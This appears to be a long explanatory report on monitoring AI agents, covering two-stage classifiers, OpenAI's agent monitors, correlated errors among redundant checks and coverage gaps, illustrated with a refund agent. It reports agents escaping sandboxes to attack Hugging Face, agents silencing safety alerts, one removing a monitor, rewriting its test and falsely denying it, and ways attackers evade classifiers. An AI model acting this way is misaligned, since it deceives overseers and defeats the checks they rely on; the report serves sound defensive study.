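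They then replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them to produce a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month's trial on real traffic, it flagged about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. This reduced average compute to about 0.055 of what the high-compute classifier uses, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. The probe also contributes to the final decision on flagged exchanges, because it and the high-compute classifier tend to make different mistakes.

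The first version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues put the new system's overhead at 3.5 per cent of the previous generation's, which would be about 0.8 per cent of the model's compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. All these figures are the company's own. Two-stage checking accounts for only part of the saving, because a more efficient version of the more compute-intensive classifier had already cut that classifier's compute to a third.

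In the same research, the earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and attackers got past it by splitting the harmful content between the two. For example, they could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless without the request. A single classifier that covered both sides cut the number of serious weaknesses found from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but cost 50 per cent more to run. Agents whose parts have different owners have a similar problem, since a check on the payment and a check on the conversation may each cover only a harmless half.

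In two-stage checking, the second check uses more compute but examines only the actions that the first one flags, so it cannot catch what the first one misses. Claude Code's auto mode addresses this weakness by setting the first check to flag anything doubtful. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent. The second check, which reasons about the flagged action before deciding, reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

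The second check, which uses more compute, also cleared some actions that it should have blocked. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised. The first check alone missed 6.6 per cent of them, and the two checks together missed 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A refund agent would often face this problem, because customers who write "just sort it out" have not said which account should receive the money.

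### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

OpenAI checks the work of its internal coding agents both before and after they act. The agents run on Codex, its coding product, inside a sandbox, a restricted area from which a program cannot reach the network or the rest of the machine without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the inline check, in which a separate reviewing agent approves or refuses any action the coding agent plans to take outside the sandbox. The reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and considers what the user wanted and how much damage the action could do. In April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

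In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after three. The sandbox's boundary therefore determines which actions the reviewer examines. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people testing the reviewer have misled it into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see it.

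Later review covers what happens inside the sandbox too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, such as deception or unauthorised access. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* sets out its four layers:

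- **Activation probes** scan the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern, at the price of many false alarms.
- **A reviewing model** reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools, with the same context that the agent had.
- **An investigating agent** can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation to reconstruct what happened.
- **An automated investigation**, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

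Coding agents' traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The model reviews it at the end of each turn, which is all the work an agent does in response to one message, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. A single turn can involve a lot of work, so an agent could do considerable damage before its first review. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart.

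The system's clearest success so far came in September 2026, during a training run rather than coding work. A model used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

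OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July's attack on Hugging Face through its current monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This illustrates how reviewing actions after they happen can still be early enough when an attack takes many steps. The test was favourable, though, because OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack and knew what the attack looked like. Nobody outside the company has published a validation. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not switched on for the evaluations in which the real attack began.

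OpenAI cannot yet say how well the probes detect previously unseen kinds of misalignment. To find out, it sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes do not flag. If the probes missed 100 bad cases, the reviewing model would receive about five of them and would still have to recognise them.

The reviewing model also depends partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning, but it would miss a harmful plan that appeared only in that reasoning.

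### Who owns the point of attachment

Every check is attached to a piece of software, and whoever controls that software can weaken or remove the check. A probe needs the model's activations, so only the company running the model can attach one. If the refund platform rents its model, neither the platform nor the retailer can add a probe or find out what the provider's probes look for.

Customers have more control over checks on the agent platform, and can switch them off. A company's administrators can make auto mode the default for all staff or disable it. In Codex, a developer can set the approval policy to "never", and OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that this leaves nothing to review. Users also make exceptions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these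 rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones. A retailer that relies on its platform's check should therefore ask who can change the settings and whether it would be told of any change.

The agent itself may be able to change the software. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates them to 3 and 6 October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a fuller account.

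On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employees' comments in Slack, a workplace chat service. The researcher had told it not to post anything there. When the monitor in the software it was working on stalled, the agent at first concluded that this instruction did not cover safety alerts, and its sub-agent warned against silencing them. The agent then ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts, and the sub-agent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings but alerted no one.

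On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a method from one program into another. The first program had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the second. It also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it wrongly said no. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it had passed the work to a sub-agent with the weaker instruction to keep monitoring "as appropriate".

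Neither run was stopped automatically, and OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating. It says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour". It is testing whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it.

The agents' own sessions were harder to tamper with than the software that agents edit or launch. Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains that the monitor for Codex runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent cannot reach. In several other cases, a monitored agent had started a new program with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since told its inline reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to automatically shut down any category of work that lacks an approved case for how it is monitored.

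Anthropic's auto mode has a safeguard relevant to the Astra case. It checks the instruction when the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back. It does this because a sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as though it came from the user, so a task the user never approved can look fully authorised.

The refund service has the same risk if its monitor is a few lines in the retailer's own code. A coding agent asked to tidy that code could delete them, and refunds would still go through. The agent could not delete a restriction held by the payment processor unless it also had the retailer's administrator access to the processor's system.

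### Confining agents instead of watching them

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that limiting what agents can do requires predicting failures, while monitoring is meant for the failures that nobody predicted. They are responding to the objection, held by some people, that companies should limit agents instead of monitoring them.

The refund agent shows the strength of the objection. If its credential allows refunds only to the account that paid for the coat, the retailer doesn't need a classifier to recognise a wrong refund or an employee to respond to an alert. The restriction also covers more than the reply suggests, because the retailer only has to foresee that money might go to the wrong account, not that the runtime will drop a line or the model will confuse two numbers.

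Agents that do a wider range of work are harder to confine. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users turn the restrictions off or write exceptions that defeat them. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets almost any program run. Looser restrictions may therefore protect users better if users leave them on.

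OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access. Also at OpenAI in 2026, agents that were already confined got out through weaknesses the company had not anticipated and attacked Hugging Face.

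Monitoring does not guarantee that anyone will understand an unforeseen failure. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not grasp the wider implications at the time. Monitors also have to be built to look for something, and OpenAI's uncertainty about its probes concerns the failures that monitoring is supposed to catch.

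The retailer should restrict payees first, because that takes little work. The restriction would not prevent the agent from refunding the same coat twice to the right account, or refunding a coat the customer never returned. The retailer could add rules against those once it had thought of them, but until then it would depend on someone noticing an unusual pattern in the refunds.

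## Several checks on the same action: added protection, cost and conflict

A retailer that restricts payees may unknowingly be adding a fourth check to refunds that three other products already examine. The platform's classifier examines the payment request, the monitoring vendor scores a copy of it, and a fraud filter bought by the security team scores it again. Each owner installs its own check and seldom has a reason to tell the others. The retailer can't easily find out that all three products check for the same signs in the same text.

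Checks bought from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A retailer that buys a check built on each model might be paying twice for nearly the same judgement.

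Redundancy is deliberate when someone has chosen the second check to cover failures of the first, tested the two together and decided what happens if they disagree. Accidental duplication may also catch some bad refunds, but nobody knows how many. Either way, each extra check adds cost and possibly delay, and may give another company a copy of the customer's messages.

### What a second check adds

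Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad refunds. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of bad refunds (0.1 × 0.1). But some faults can make both checks fail. For example, if the runtime drops the line with the correct account, that line will be missing from the input of every check that reads the runtime's text.

Reliability engineers call these common cause failures, and Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) set out a framework for including them in risk estimates in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a common cause makes every component in a group fail together. If *q* is each check's miss rate and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, then two checks both miss a bad refund with probability

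$$P \approx \beta q + \left((1-\beta)q\right)^2$$

With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this gives 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 per cent. The version in PTC's *Beta Factor Model* leaves out the chance that separate failures coincide, so it gives 3 per cent.

False alarms also accumulate. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 2 per cent of good refunds, and any one of them can block a refund, together they block 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent of good refunds. The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements.

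| Arrangement | Bad refunds missed, independent errors | Bad refunds missed, 30% shared | Good refunds held, independent errors | Good refunds held, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Two, either can block | 1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Three, any can block | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Four, any can block | 0.01% | 3.0% | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Three, majority decides | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

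On the shared-cause figures, adding similar checks never brings the miss rate below 3 per cent. If 100 of every 100,000 refunds are bad, a second check stops six or seven more bad refunds and delays about 210 good ones for each bad one it stops. A third check delays about 3,000 good refunds for each additional bad refund it stops. Majority voting avoids most of these delays, but someone has to collect the verdicts, and separate owners rarely send them to one place.

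### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent errors. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared 241 results per test with those of a trusted reference program.

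The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

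A preliminary analysis found that all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed inherently subtle parts of the problem more than the specification. They cautioned that they had tested one small program and had not shown that the method never works. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

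The result has since held up with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 tests.

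Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of it.

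### Correlated errors among language models

Many monitors are language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second, compared with about 13 and 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The pattern for accuracy was similar when 20 models rated job applicants.

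Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure only the agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

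Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and their results are correlational.

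Later studies express the loss as an effective number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three of the strongest recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two replies. They were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

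Studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from different families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among small models, and Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between strong models from different providers as between models from one provider. In their tests, the correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between a strong model and a small, openly available one.

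If two checks each miss a fraction *q* of bad refunds and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that both miss is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). The table assumes that *q* is 10 per cent and that the correlations from these studies' tasks also hold for refunds. The correlations for refunds may be different.

| Pair of checks | Error correlation | Bad refunds both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
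| Strong model and small open model, from Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different families, from *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair among nine models, from Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, from *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Three strong models from different providers, from Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% |

On these figures, the assumption that 30 per cent of misses are shared looks too low for two strong models. Using products built specifically for judging may not help, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two such products tended to be wrong in the same places as general language models. Safety filters also have weak subjects in common. In one set of tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), their average score was 0.715 out of 1 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which is closer to what a refund fraudster does.

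### When the agent and its monitor share a model family

A monitor can also make the same errors as the agent it watches. Suppose a badly worded note in the order leads the agent's model to choose account 4471. A monitor from the same family may read the note the same way and approve the refund. Kim and colleagues found this problem in models used as judges, which mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), models from all four families tested also favoured candidates from their own family, supporting them 55.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48.3 per cent for others.

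A monitor that uses the agent's own model in the same conversation is worse. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action they have just taken as safer than the same action shown in a fresh conversation. A monitor on the agent's own model should therefore at least start with a fresh context.

A monitor from another model family is a reasonable precaution, but the retailer would probably gain more from checks that use different evidence. A gateway rule that matches the payee to the order doesn't use the note, but it would still fail if the order listed a closed account. The processor's payee restriction would catch that error too, because it doesn't depend on the order.

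### When one check allows and another blocks

Two checks can disagree even if neither is faulty. Their owners may have chosen different balances between missing bad actions and blocking good ones. The 18 safety filters compared in *TRACE* (2026) differed in this way. The checks may also read different material. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to the text changed input filters' verdicts in about 14 per cent of cases. So the platform's check, which reads only the chat, might allow a refund, while the retailer's check, which also reads the order, blocks it.

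If every check must pass before the payment goes out, a single block stops it even when the other checks approve. Problems arise when an action has several steps or routes. Suppose the agent marks the order as refunded and the gateway then blocks the payment. The database now shows a refund that the customer never received. Or the platform might retry through a second route that avoids the gateway, and the payment would go out despite the block.

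Older systems settled such conflicts in advance. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway controls in which two programs ran side by side, and the signals turned red if they disagreed. In the same situation, the Airbus A310 disconnected its automatic flap control, which was acceptable because the crew had a backup procedure. Both designs needed a safe state to fall back on. For an agent, the default has to suit the action, because holding a refund for an hour is usually safe but holding a request to cancel a stolen card is not.

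For refunds, four rules would cover most conflicts:

- A block stands, however many other checks allow the action, until someone whom the retailer has named for that kind of block releases it.
- An "allow" covers only the question that the check examined. A processor that has confirmed the credential has not approved the payee.
- A block applies to the refund, not to one request. The processor therefore needs the order reference, so that it can refuse a second attempt by another route.
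- Nothing marks the order as refunded until the processor accepts the payment, and a hold that expires becomes a refusal with a notice to the retailer.

The retailer should make the final decision on refunds because it answers to the customer. But it can't overrule a processor that refuses a payment for legal reasons, or a model provider that enforces its own terms.

### Merging alerts about one event

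Four checks that each catch 90 per cent of bad refunds will produce an average of 3.6 alerts per bad refund. If each alert opens a separate case, four people may investigate the same refund, and two of them may reverse the same payment. False alarms overlap less. On 100,000 good refunds, four independent checks with a 2 per cent false alarm rate would raise 8,000 alerts about some 7,760 different refunds. Merging alerts about the same refund therefore does little to reduce the workload from false alarms, but it keeps people from handling the same bad refund separately.

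It is safest to merge alerts by the identifier of the action, such as tool request `call_9f2` or refund `rf_55018`. Merging by time or similar wording could put two bad refunds in one case and hide the second. The merged case should keep every original verdict, its time and what the check had read, and it should take the highest severity any owner gave. A later alert with new evidence should reopen a closed case. If one fault affects 50 refunds, the retailer needs 50 linked cases, because it has to trace each customer's money separately.

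Readers of a merged case should not treat four alerts as four independent pieces of evidence. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The case could group alerts by their underlying evidence, counting three classifiers run on the same chat as roughly one source and the processor's payee record as another.

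A lone alert can also be right, so dismissing every alert that the other checks do not support would discard valuable evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

### Stating who relies on which check

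An owner may do less when other owners also check the same action. Knight and Leveson recorded arguments that each version of a program could be less reliable because voting among the versions would make up for it, and a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. In the refund case, the platform may leave checking payees to the processor, while the processor assumes that the retailer's policy covers them.

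Suppose two owners check less carefully, so that each check misses 25 per cent of bad refunds. If they assume the checks are independent, they expect both checks to miss only 6.3 per cent, fewer than the 10 per cent that one careful check would miss. But if 30 per cent of each check's misses have a shared cause, both miss about 10.6 per cent.

A short reliance register would expose these assumptions. The retailer could keep one like this:

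| Check and owner | Question it answers | Evidence it reads | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee restriction, payment processor | Did this account pay for the coat? | Original payment | Retailer and platform |
| Matching rule, retailer's gateway | Does the payee match the order? | Order and payment request | Retailer |
| Classifier, agent platform | Did the customer ask for this? | Chat and payment request | Nobody, as a sole safeguard |
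| Refund monitor, retailer | Has this order had a refund before? | Orders and completed refunds | Retailer |

Each owner should confirm its own row and agree to give notice before it changes or switches off a check that others rely on. If two rows have the same question and evidence, the retailer can ask whether it needs both. If a question has no row, nobody has agreed to check it.

The register still doesn't show how often the checks fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The retailer could run 400 known bad refunds through a test copy of the system, where no money moves, and count how many get past both of two checks. If each check misses 10 per cent of bad refunds, about 4 should get past both when the errors are independent, and about 14 when 30 per cent of the errors have a shared cause. If the count is near 14,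 the retailer would have reason to replace one check with another that uses different evidence before adding a third.

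## Gaps in coverage and how to measure them

Running 400 bad refunds through a test system shows how often two checks fail on the refunds that reach them, but not how many agent actions never reach a check. Coverage is the share of agent activity that someone records and examines, out of a stated total. The retailer probably has several agents by now, and it needs this figure for all of them because no check can catch a problem in an action it never receives.

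### Causes of gaps

Some agents are missing from every list. Suppose a member of the returns team signs up for an online agent service, gives it her own login to the order database and has it answer customers' emails. The database logs the agent's activity under her name, so the security team has no reason to investigate. The survey cited in *Who Can Say No?* suggests that such unapproved agents are common.

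A registered agent may run on software that the monitoring product does not support, or supports only at extra cost. Microsoft logs the activity of its own Copilot assistants automatically once a company enables auditing. It charges by use to log other vendors' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days. A company that adds another vendor's agent without arranging to pay would presumably find no record of it in Microsoft's logs.

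Monitoring an agent may not cover everything the agent starts. If the refund agent hands a lookup to a sub-agent that runs as a separate program, someone has to install recording software there too. A developer who runs a copy of the refund agent on a laptop with a personal key to the model creates a similar gap, because the copy's calls to the model bypass the gateway.

Sometimes the software fails to write a record that its owner promised. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog changed the settings of a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. They found that sharing the agent, publishing it, and changing its sign-in or logging settings left no entry in the customer's audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four changes as logged (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Sampling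 also leaves out records, but deliberately.

Other records are collected, but nobody examines them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the attack began.

The hardest gap to notice is probably a handoff that each owner thinks another is monitoring. When the payment service is down, a scheduled program retries the refund overnight. The platform stops monitoring once its agent has finished, and the processor checks only the credential, the amount and whether the payee exists. The product team, which wrote the retry program, assumes the other two would catch a mistake. Nobody compares the retried payment with the order, even though each owner can show that it did its job.

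### Coverage as a product

An action is covered only if the company knows about the agent, the runtime records the action, the record reaches the monitor, and a person or program examines it. Coverage is therefore the product of four shares:

$$C = k \times i \times d \times e$$

Here *k* is the share of all agent activity that comes from known agents, *i* is the share of that activity that the runtimes record, *d* is the share of those records that arrive, and *e* is the share of the arriving records that somebody examines. The table shows invented figures for 100,000 actions by the retailer's agents.

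| Step | Who reports the figure | Share | Actions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the register | Retailer's security team | 90% | 90,000 |
| The runtime records the action | Agent platform | 95% | 85,500 |
| The record arrives | Cloud host | 99% | 84,645 |
| Someone examines the record | Monitoring vendor | 80% | 67,716 |

Overall coverage is about 68 per cent, although three of the four owners can truthfully report 90 per cent or more. Each owner counts only from the point where its own work begins, so the cloud host can't count records that the platform never made, and the platform can't count agents that run elsewhere. A manager who reads the four reports separately could easily believe that the company examines nearly everything.

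The losses at each step show where to spend money. Nobody examines 16,929 of the records that arrive, and another 10,000 actions are missed because the agents that took them are unregistered. Only 855 records are lost in transit. Delivering every record would raise coverage to 68.4 per cent, whereas examining 90 per cent of the records that arrive would raise it to 76.2 per cent.

The calculation works only if each share is a share of what the previous step covered. If the monitoring vendor examines 80 per cent of refund records but almost none from other agents, 80 per cent is the wrong figure to multiply. The shares must also count activity rather than agents, since the five agents missing from a register of 45 might do 1 per cent of the work or half of it. The formula also leaves out the overnight retry program if the retailer does not count it as part of an agent.

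### How the total changes the answer

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from all the company's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). METR published the estimate in October, but it describes the system as it stood on or before 21 July (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

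Both figures can be right, because METR's total includes agents that do other work. Suppose, as an invented example, that coding agents produced 80 per cent of the wider traffic and OpenAI monitored 99.9 per cent of that, but only a fifth of the rest. Overall coverage would be 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 84 per cent, which is within METR's range. Some of the real difference may also come from changes between March and July. Actual coverage could have been lower than METR's range, because traffic that was eligible for monitoring was not necessarily examined.

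OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) confirms that the company's monitoring was limited in scope. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models, and had not applied its monitors to every run in which a model used tools. The March figure referred only to coding agents, and anyone who applied it to all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

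OpenAI has since said that by late October it monitored all internal traffic from Codex and every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also monitored "most" workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) claims coverage of most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An outside evaluator could disprove a claim of full coverage by finding one unmonitored run, but a claim to cover "most" workloads is much harder to check because it could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

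The total is even less settled for agents on the open market. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents but mention a public directory of more than 600 "agentic" systems and products. A monitoring vendor that supported 27 agents could claim 90 per cent coverage of the index, but at most 4.5 per cent of the directory. A retailer should therefore ask any vendor what it counted, in what unit and on what date, and whether "covered" means that a monitor could examine the activity or that it did examine it.

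### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

A defect in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how a customer can have a gap without knowing it. Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a company's files. The customer's audit log should name each file Copilot uses, but in 2025 some entries did not.

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed the problem by accident on 4 July 2025, while generating log entries to test a product that Pistachio was developing. Some of the entries were incomplete. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. The behaviour had changed by 10 July, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August.

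Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the defect, and heise online's *AI assistant* confirms that it informed neither customers nor the public. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because it rated the defect "important" rather than "critical" and customers did not have to install anything. The heise article adds that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. The gap was therefore public for about a year before the fix, but a company that relied on its audit log might never have heard of it.

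Korman concludes that any company with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect audit log. He infers this from having come across the defect by chance, and he works for a company that sells security products. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), notes that nobody has reported any direct harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator would have used the missing log entries to find such harm.

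The fix corrected new records, but a company investigating a leak from June 2025 would still rely on the old ones. If it didn't know about the defect, it would take a file's absence from the log as evidence that Copilot had not opened it, which amounts to setting *i* at 100 per cent in the coverage formula.

### Comparing the register with other records

The retailer can't tell from its register which agents are missing, so it has to compare the register with records kept for other purposes. Bills show who pays for models and agent services. Network records show which machines connect to them, and identity records show which credentials programs use and how often. Each kind of record misses some agents. The refund platform calls the model under its own account, so the retailer's bills contain only the platform's fee. The returns employee's unapproved agent uses her login, so it would stand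 out only through unusual activity, such as signing in at three in the morning or looking up 200 orders an hour.

One kind of record can also partly make up for a failure in another. While Copilot Studio's log lacked changes to agents' settings, Datadog Security Labs could still use sign-in records to identify who had used the product. An investigator could use these records to decide whom to ask, but not to find out what each person had changed.

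Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many agents are on neither, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose bills reveal 40 agents, network records reveal 30, and 24 appear in both. The network records therefore contain 24 of the 40 agents found through bills, or 60 per cent. If they contain the same share of all agents, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

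The two lists together name 46 agents, and about four more are on neither, for a total of about 50. A register of 45 would contain 90 per cent of them. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an agent more likely to be on the other. But an agent that an employee runs at home on a free trial is on neither list, so the true total is probably above 50 and the register's coverage below 90 per cent.

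The parts inside an agent are harder still to count. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects of the kind companies use to build AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies on other software, but installing these and everything they depended on in turn brought in 11,508 packages. A register of only the declared dependencies would omit much of the software that could break the recording.

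### Test events and silence alarms

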